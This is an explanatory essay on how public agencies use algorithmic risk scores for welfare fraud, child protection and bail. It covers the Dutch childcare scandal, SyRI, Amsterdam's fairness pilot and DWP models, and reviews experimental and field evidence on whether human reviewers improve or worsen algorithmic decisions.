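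The rules gave the official little reason to clear anyone. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or one late payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the authorities to reclaim the entire benefit, so an official looking for a fault could find one in the file of a family that had never tried to cheat. The authorities also had to prove that their fraud detection brought in enough money to cover its cost.

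The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty is right not to blame the model for all of this, because the recovery rules would have ruined families however the authorities had selected them. The model exposed foreign parents to those rules more often than Dutch parents.

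Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also withholds information from its reviewers, but for a better reason. Since May 2022 it has used a machine learning model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit. A high score pauses the payment until a caseworker reviews the request. The department removes the score, mixes in control-group cases, and does not tell caseworkers whether the model made the referral. According to the National Audit Office, this is meant to guard against human bias, and it should also limit automation bias, because caseworkers have no score to defer to.

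The department found the model about three times as good as random selection at identifying fraud risk, and the median delay for legitimate requests was one day. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected around 7,000 of the flagged requests over three years. This is reasonable evidence that people can review flagged requests without simply confirming the flags. However, the savings were small (£4.4 million), and the department could not say what the model had cost.

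A drawback of blind review is that a caseworker who doesn't know a model was involved cannot notice that the model keeps making the same mistake.

### When nobody outside can check the model

Dutch authorities also used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which linked files from different public bodies and produced "risk reports" on people whose data suggested fraud. Civil society groups sued the state and called the system a dragnet. The state replied that SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, and that an agency had to examine any discrepancy before making a decision with legal consequences.

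The Hague District Court (2020) could not establish what SyRI really was. The state had withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour, and gave the court no other verifiable information. The law allowed 17 categories of data, each of which could be large. It did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report on them existed, so people could find out only by asking for access to a register.

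The court reviewed the law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state may interfere with this right only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, which means that the benefit of the measure has to justify the intrusion. The court read this test together with data protection principles such as transparency and collecting no more data than the purpose requires. It concluded that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", according to the judiciary's own summary (Rechtspraak, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The legislation therefore had no binding effect.

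The two parts of the court's reasoning depend on each other, since a court can hardly weigh an intrusion whose extent it cannot determine. The law failed despite the promise that an official would later examine each discrepancy. The judgment ended the system but did not reveal how it had picked people. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, the court declined to order disclosure of the risk models, and the state did not appeal.

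Journalists learned much more about Rotterdam's model, because the city eventually gave them the code, the training data and the model. Between 2017 and 2021 the city scored welfare recipients and investigated those with the highest scores. The inputs included mental health history, relationships and languages, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, and few of the people under investigation knew that a score was the reason. *Rotterdam Risk Score* reports that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. An official reviewing one single mother's file could not tell from it that the model kept selecting single mothers.

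Sweden's social insurance agency refused to give Lighthouse Reports comparable access. It would not say how many people its models had flagged, or whether it had trained them on random samples. The answer to the second question would have shown how far the models depended on earlier suspicions. The agency even declared some information confidential that it had already published in its annual reports. The journalists used a 2018 report by the agency's independent supervisor to investigate anyway. The European AI & Society Fund, which backs Lighthouse, reports in *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe* that the journalists' analysis concluded that the fraud model was discriminatory. Amnesty International said that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and called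 on the agency to stop using it.

The agencies' argument for secrecy has some force, because a claimant who knew that the model flagged round numbers in declared earnings could avoid them. The argument is much weaker for characteristics such as age or nationality, which nobody can change to escape a check, and it hardly applies to statistics on how often the flags are wrong for each group.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

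Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, left gender and ethnicity out of the model, hired consultants, and sought advice from a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project.

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version show that how biased the model looked depended on the measure.

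| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth, again because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones actually counted as worth investigating. When groups differ like this, making an imperfect model fairer on one measure makes it less fair on another. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that the burden of needless investigation would fall evenly on both groups.

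The city reweighted the training data to reduce the model's bias against non-Western applicants. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. This removed most of the gap on the test data. But the bias reversed when the city used the model on all incoming applications in a pilot in mid-2023. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The three-month sample was small, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

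The pilot also failed on efficiency, because investigations increased while the likelihood that one was justified barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. The city could have raised it easily, but it is not clear that this would have removed the new bias. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. By then it had spent hundreds of thousands of euros on it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

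The city went back to having caseworkers select cases, although its own comparison had found that they wrongly investigated women more often than men. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, considers it almost impossible to rule out discrimination by technical means. She suggests that agencies might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

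### The Universal Credit trial

In November 2026 the DWP confirmed that it was testing machine learning to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Until then it had chosen some claims using simple rules and others at random. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department will keep some of the model's criteria confidential and that, according to a spokesperson, a staff member will always decide selected cases.

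Critics at the Administrative Fairness Lab, the research group Meers belongs to, point out that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. At a million reviews a year, the payment would be right in 790,000. The 21% figure comes from reviews selected by the old method, so it cannot count against the new model and is closer to a baseline that the model has to improve on.

It is hard to tell whether the old method found errors more often than random selection would have. The National Audit Office found that 20% of targeted reviews in 2024–25 uncovered an error, compared with 24% in the random sample that the department uses for its annual statistics. The department objects that the random sample counts any error above 10p, whereas the reviews are meant to find larger ones. In its own equality analysis, the department put the gain from targeting at about 12 percentage points. The programme already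 reviews some claims at random, so the department could answer the question by publishing the results for both groups under the same definition of an error.

The reply that staff take every decision has some merit, since review agents completed about one case a day in 2024–25, which leaves time to examine each one properly. But the critics object largely to claimants being selected, which the reply does not address. Many of the agents also work for a contractor, TP, and have no authority to decide on entitlement. They collect the evidence, interview the claimant and pass the case to the department if it needs a decision. A claimant whose payments are correct may therefore go through the whole review without a civil servant deciding anything.

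In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department answered that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. Because of the word "directly", this answer would be accurate even if a model sent claims to a review agent, who then referred any that looked suspicious to the fraud team.

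### Whether selection is a decision, and what equality law requires

Whether the limits on automated decisions apply to selection by software depends largely on what happens before a person looks at the case. In the Dutch childcare system, payments stopped before that point, so selection was plainly more than preparation for a decision. The British model for advances also pauses a payment automatically, but usually for a day, and a court might consider that effect too slight for the limits to apply, even if the applicant is short of money.

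The Hague District Court held that a SyRI risk report had no legal effect of its own but did significantly affect the person's private life. It left open whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR. The later SCHUFA ruling makes it easier to treat a score as a decision when someone else draws strongly on it, but the ruling is hard to apply to the selection of cases. An investigator may rely entirely on the score to choose whom to investigate, then not use it when deciding what the evidence proves.

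Equality law largely avoids this difficulty, because it covers how a public body treats people at every stage. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. British public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality.

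In its October 2024 analysis of Targeted Case Reviews, the DWP found no direct discrimination, on the ground that any Universal Credit claimant could be selected. That argument is weak, because a system that can select anyone can still select some people more often because of their race. The DWP accepted that the rules selected some protected groups more often, attributed this to higher error rates in those groups, and justified the disparity by the additional errors that targeting finds. If the 12-point gain is wrong, that justification is much weaker.

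The disparities in the advances model are harder to defend. The department compared how often the model flagged each group with how often caseworkers confirmed fraud, and found that the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals. A higher rate of fraud in a group cannot justify referring more of its members than that rate would predict. The National Audit Office lists nationality among the non-protected characteristics that the department examined, although the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race.

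The department could test the advances model only for age, one of the nine characteristics that the Act protects, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions about the other eight. The department therefore cannot tell whether the model over-refers disabled people or women, and a claimant who suspects that it does has no figures to prove it.

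## How people respond to algorithmic advice in experiments

The value of a human review depends on whether the reviewer can tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know the right answers and can show the same cases to people with and without the advice.

### When review improves accuracy

Consider a decision with two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a claim. The algorithm is right with probability *a*. The reviewer overrides wrong advice with probability *h* and right advice with probability *f*. The final decision is right if the reviewer keeps right advice or overrides wrong advice, so its accuracy is:

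a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more of the algorithm's decisions than they wrongly overturn. Let a be the share of cases the algorithm gets right, h the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review then improves accuracy only if (1 − a)h exceeds af. Suppose that a = 0.9, h = 0.4 and f = 0.05. Out of 1,000 cases, the algorithm gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 errors but wrongly overturns 45 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

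This reviewer has some skill, being eight times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. But right advice is nine times as common, so that ratio has to be more than nine before review helps. If the algorithm were right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 99. Review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and here only 40 out of 85 are.

The result changes if the reviewer sees only some of the cases. The fraud model in the earlier million-claim example classified about 90% of all claims correctly, but only 14% of its flags were right. Among the flagged claims, a reviewer with the same h and f would raise accuracy from 14% to about 48%. The formula also counts all errors equally, but an agency may reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy if its reviewers mostly prevent wrongful suspensions and mostly introduce small overpayments.

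Automation bias lowers h, the share of wrong advice that reviewers override. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. It raises f, the share of correct advice that reviewers override. Making reviewers more sceptical in general raises both. If a reviewer overrode a random tenth of the advice from a tool that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by eight percentage points. Raising h alone requires reviewers to be able to tell which advice is wrong, for example through facts the algorithm lacked, relevant expertise or time to check. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies and reported that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduces automation bias.

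### People with the tool and the tool alone

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers in the United States to read profiles of criminal defendants and estimate how likely each was to be arrested or miss their court date if released before trial. The profiles described real defendants whom courts had released, so the outcomes were known. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw a risk score from a statistical model.

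Seeing the model's score made people more accurate, but on average they still did worse than the model alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people without the score averaged 0.756, people with it 0.786, and the model 0.807. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it, and 10.1% for the model. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the score did better than the model. Participants could not tell how accurate the model was on the cases they saw, and those who felt most confident in their own predictions tended to do worse.

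People may also fail to catch the largest errors. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly university students, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. They chose between estimates from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate they chose unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

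Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its estimates and seven percentage points more often when they could, but the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants who could adjust the estimates changed 63% of them, so they were not simply rubber-stamping the model. They adjusted the least accurate estimates slightly less often than the others (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts.

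The loss of accuracy was small. Reviewers had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model and never learned whether they had been right, so they had no way to tell when the model had made a large error. A benefits official who can telephone the claimant has a better chance of spotting such an error.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in average performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). The results varied widely between experiments, and much of the variation remains unexplained.

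People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. This means people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

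Supporters and critics of human review can both cite these figures because they are making different comparisons. Where the law forbids a solely automated decision, an agency has to choose between officials with the tool and officials without it, and on average people did better with the tool. But if the agency presents its officials as a safeguard against the tool's errors, the relevant comparison is between officials using the tool and the tool alone. People improved on the tool's own results mainly in tasks they already did better than the tool, and agencies often buy tools for tasks where officials don't have that advantage.

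### Selective adherence and discrimination

Average accuracy can hide differences in how reviewers treat different groups. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, a risk score that was higher than people would have estimated unaided influenced their predictions more for black defendants than for white ones. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the score) to 1 (adopting it), its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score indicated for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Part of the difference arose because they reacted to prior convictions and similar facts that the score already reflected.

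*Selective adherence* means following algorithmic advice when it matches one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and discounting it otherwise. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc 2023) tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three Dutch studies with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. In the first, citizens received a prediction of teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The study found no automation bias.

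The second study repeated this test with the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, so the algorithm did not create the prejudice, nor did its apparent neutrality remove it.

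The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study differed from the earlier ones in both participants and timing, so it cannot show whether officials are generally less prone to selective adherence or were only unusually careful at the time.

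In an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that Dutch police officers responded selectively, trusting and following recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. This can lead officers to reject faulty recommendations, but also sound ones that contradict a prejudice.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and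 favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair system's advice as often as the generic system's. Without advice, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair system's advice removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans, while the generic system's advice led them to discriminate against women. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

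These professionals often went against the advice they were given. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion. Yet the generic system still changed which gender they favoured, so a high override rate does not prove that reviewers are filtering out a system's bias. One limitation is that participants were paid for choosing applicants who performed well, but not for being fair. Some employers set similar incentives, and professionals in the follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair.

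### How a score changes the weight given to risk

A better prediction does not always lead to a better decision. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant has to weigh the risk of release against the defendant's liberty, and data cannot determine the right balance. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh the two. Their 2,140 participants, again online workers, decided either whether to release defendants or whether to grant government home-improvement loans.

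The researchers separated the risk that participants perceived from what they decided to do about it, because a participant might detain more people simply after learning that they were riskier. The score improved predictions, but it also changed how participants acted on a given level of perceived risk. In the release task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, and government aid fell by 8.3%.

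These effects are modest, but they amount to a policy change that no legislature adopted. An agency that checked only whether its officials' predictions had improved would count the tool as a success and miss the change.

### Testing the usual remedies

Explanations, confidence figures, warnings and changes to the order of work are all meant to help reviewers use advice better. Green and Chen (2019) compared several of these measures in one experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In it, 1,156 participants predicted how released defendants would behave and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. The table gives average accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

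| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The score, then the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The score alone | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The score after making their own prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| For comparison: the model without a person | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Of two other groups, one saw the score with an explanation of the factors behind it, and the other found the model's prediction already filled in as their answer. Neither was significantly more or less accurate than the group that saw the score alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference on average. Explanations did not affect the Dutch police officers' trust either. An explanation may still help the person affected to contest a decision, but these experiments did not test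 that.

Participants made less accurate predictions when they received feedback on outcomes than when they saw only the score. Each outcome was either yes or no, and after seeing the first outcome, many participants moved their predictions towards 0% or 100%. Training that shows officials how individual cases turned out could have the same effect unless it also teaches them that an event with a 30% risk will sometimes happen.

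Having people make their own prediction before seeing the score was the only remedy that improved on simply showing them the score. Part of the gain came from practice, since their initial predictions were better than those of people who never saw a score. Predicting first also reduced racial bias. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, the difference in the score's influence on predictions about black and white defendants fell from 0.38 to 0.07. But people who predicted first were still less accurate than the model alone.

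Reviewers who decide first may lose the benefit of doing so once they see wrong advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the third. Of those who judged the third defendant before seeing the advice, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

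The first group then saw the advice and could confirm or change their answers. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34.2% among people who had received the advice at the start. Few participants in either group accepted the wrong advice outright. About 45% chose a "medium" probability of guilt, although the testimony pointed clearly one way. In the two cases where the advice was right, people who saw it first judged better than those who had not yet seen it. An agency that uses this method should therefore record the first judgement, so that it can check whether the advice made it better or worse.

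These experiments provide little evidence that warnings work. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a notice about the limitations of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and told courts to use discretion with each defendant. Such a notice works only if readers can tell when the score is unreliable. In Green and Chen's comparison, participants could not judge the score's accuracy, however it was presented. The Joint Research Centre gave a more specific warning, naming gender and nationality as the problem, but the professionals still followed the generic system as often as the fair one. Those interviewed afterwards asked for guidance on when to override the system, which a general warning does not give.

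### What short tasks cannot show about officials

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who spent a short time on unfamiliar cases. Green and Chen accept that practitioners differ from them, but argue that the results may also apply to practitioners, because studies have found many of the same biases in judges and financial professionals. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed sentence in simulated cases. A risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

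Using professionals solves only part of the problem. The judges in that experiment did not sentence real defendants, and the bankers lent small sums in a game. Real officials may know the family involved, ask for a missing document or consult a colleague, which could raise h. They may also have a quota, hundreds of similar files and a manager who asks about every override, which could lower it. A 20-minute experiment also cannot show what happens to officials' attention after a year of mostly correct advice, or whether they learn where a particular tool tends to fail.

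Officials can respond to algorithmic advice very differently from volunteers in experiments. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, which predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Only 16.7% of their participants accepted the wrong advice, whereas officials using the real system reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes cases where the advice was correct, but they are no reason to assume that officials are as willing to disagree as volunteers. Experiments in which people work alone also cannot show how colleagues interpret a score together. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of real case discussions and found that workers disregarded mid-range scores.

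Most of the experiments described here used scores, grades or short recommendations, so their results may not carry over to an official who receives several paragraphs from a language model. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make such advice seem more credible, which would tend to lower h. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

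People and AI may also work together better on drafting than on choosing between fixed options. In the meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions, although the gain over whichever of the two did better alone was not statistically significant. But a refusal letter is both a text and a decision on a claim. An official may improve the wording and leave a wrong refusal in place, or correct the outcome and leave a false statement of fact in the reasons. The formula would count the first letter as a failure and the second as a success, although the claimant would have grounds to object to both.

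## What happened when officials used the tools

Field studies can show what officials do with a tool over months of real cases, but the right decision in those cases is rarely known. Researchers have to judge decisions by what happened later, such as a child's injury or a defendant's new arrest, and the decision itself may have changed that outcome. The strongest studies address this problem by comparing similar cases in which officials did and did not have the tool.

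### A trial in child protection

The best evidence that officials can contribute something beyond a score comes from a large county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied an experiment there that ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Software randomly divided families into two groups, and teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for only one group. The analysis covers 4,681 children.

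The score estimated the chance that the county would place a child in foster care within two years, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could already look up, and did not use the new allegation. Teams could ignore the score and received no explanation of it, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

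Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so this result is only suggestive. The main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six components in advance but not the formula for combining them, and a simple count of visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100). Repeat reports to the hotline did not change significantly. The tool's lead developer also co-leads the research programme that includes the trial, which is another reason to replicate it elsewhere.

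The teams did not follow the score mechanically. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they investigated high-scoring families hardly more often than low-scoring ones. But they picked different families when they had the score. Investigators then found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6% without it. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards than those not investigated when teams had no score.

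Grimon and Mills favour the explanation that the score saved effort. With the family's history summed up in a single number, a team could concentrate on the new allegation and ask whether anything had changed. The meeting notes fit this account. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and similarly more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But the trial cannot rule out that the score simply reminded people to think about the family's past.

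The law did not allow a trial in which the score alone decided whom to investigate, so Grimon and Mills simulated investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favoured the algorithm by assuming that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. Even then, workers with the tool did slightly better than the score alone under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, although the difference was not statistically significant. Using the score alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose without the tool.

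The evidence on small groups is much weaker. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than other children, while teams with the tool investigated both at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income also seemed to shrink by half or more, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four gaps, but that result came from a statistical command that could not handle the analysis.

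### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Colorado trial could not show whether workers notice wrong scores, but a software fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool made it possible to test this. After the tool launched in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so hotline staff saw incorrect scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores staff saw with those the model should have produced.

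Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. This held even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it, for example to close a case with a very high predicted risk of foster care. They had heard the caller's account and could open the family's records, so they had some means of noticing that a score did not fit the case.

This is good evidence that experienced staff do not accept every score they are shown, but weaker evidence that they would catch a serious failure, because most of the displayed scores were correct or close to it. The fault also did not affect families at random, so the affected families may have differed from others in ways that made staff more cautious.

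### Judges with and without a score

American courts have tested a similar arrangement for bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either release on a signature or cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free.

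Dane County ran the first randomised field trial of such a score. Court staff gave the judge a printout if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The judge could accept, modify or ignore the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

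*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that judges with the printout followed its advice 70% of the time. The figure is 75.5% according to the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases *without* seeing it. Most of the apparent compliance would therefore have happened anyway, since the printout raised agreement by less than six percentage points.

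Nobody can observe how a defendant in jail would have behaved if released, so the judge's full error rate is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still use random assignment to estimate whether the printout changed that rate, and they found no significant change. They also estimated that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble. This may be partly because the formula was stricter. Among cases without a printout, it recommended cash bail in 36.5%, while the judge imposed it in 25.2%.

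The Wisconsin trial involved only one judge, but *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in 9,855 cases from a larger trial in Utah. Utah judges made the first bail decision from a paper file, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. Without the score, they imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases. With the score, they did so in 46.1%. Overall agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to about 48%, nearly the same increase as in Wisconsin but from a far lower starting point.

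Whether the Utah decisions improved depends on how much weight one gives to the harm of cash bail itself. Imai and colleagues calculated results for a range of values and found that the case for showing judges the score grew stronger as the assumed harm of cash bail increased. At other values, the result was ambiguous or favoured judges deciding without the score.

### Which overrides help

Individual decision-makers can differ widely from the average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

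A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both predict it equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, estimating how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They could make this comparison because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift.

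By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Across all the judges, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. They did not override it more often than the weaker judges, or for visibly different defendants. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After another defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in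 misconduct rates.

These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool, but the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so a tool could not do worse merely because someone had set its threshold too strictly. The Dane County analysis tested the tool's actual recommendations, which depended on its threshold.

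Some overrides also serve goals that a score leaves out. In the early 2000s, Virginia began using a risk score to identify nonviolent offenders whom judges could spare jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges granted this leniency to fewer than half of the offenders recommended for it. Even so, offenders who only just qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

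Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the riskier people. Judges appeared to use the score less over time.

One reason is that judges were often lenient towards young offenders, whose scores are high because youth strongly predicts reoffending. Courts have traditionally been lenient towards young people because they regard them as less to blame. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only four. A study that counted only reoffending would treat these overrides as mistakes, although a judge may lawfully consider blame in sentencing. That defence does not cover judges'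 greater likelihood of being lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

### Records of near-total acceptance

Elsewhere, officials seem to accept almost all of a tool's results. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. The risk level it assigns determines her protection, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the level by hand but kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

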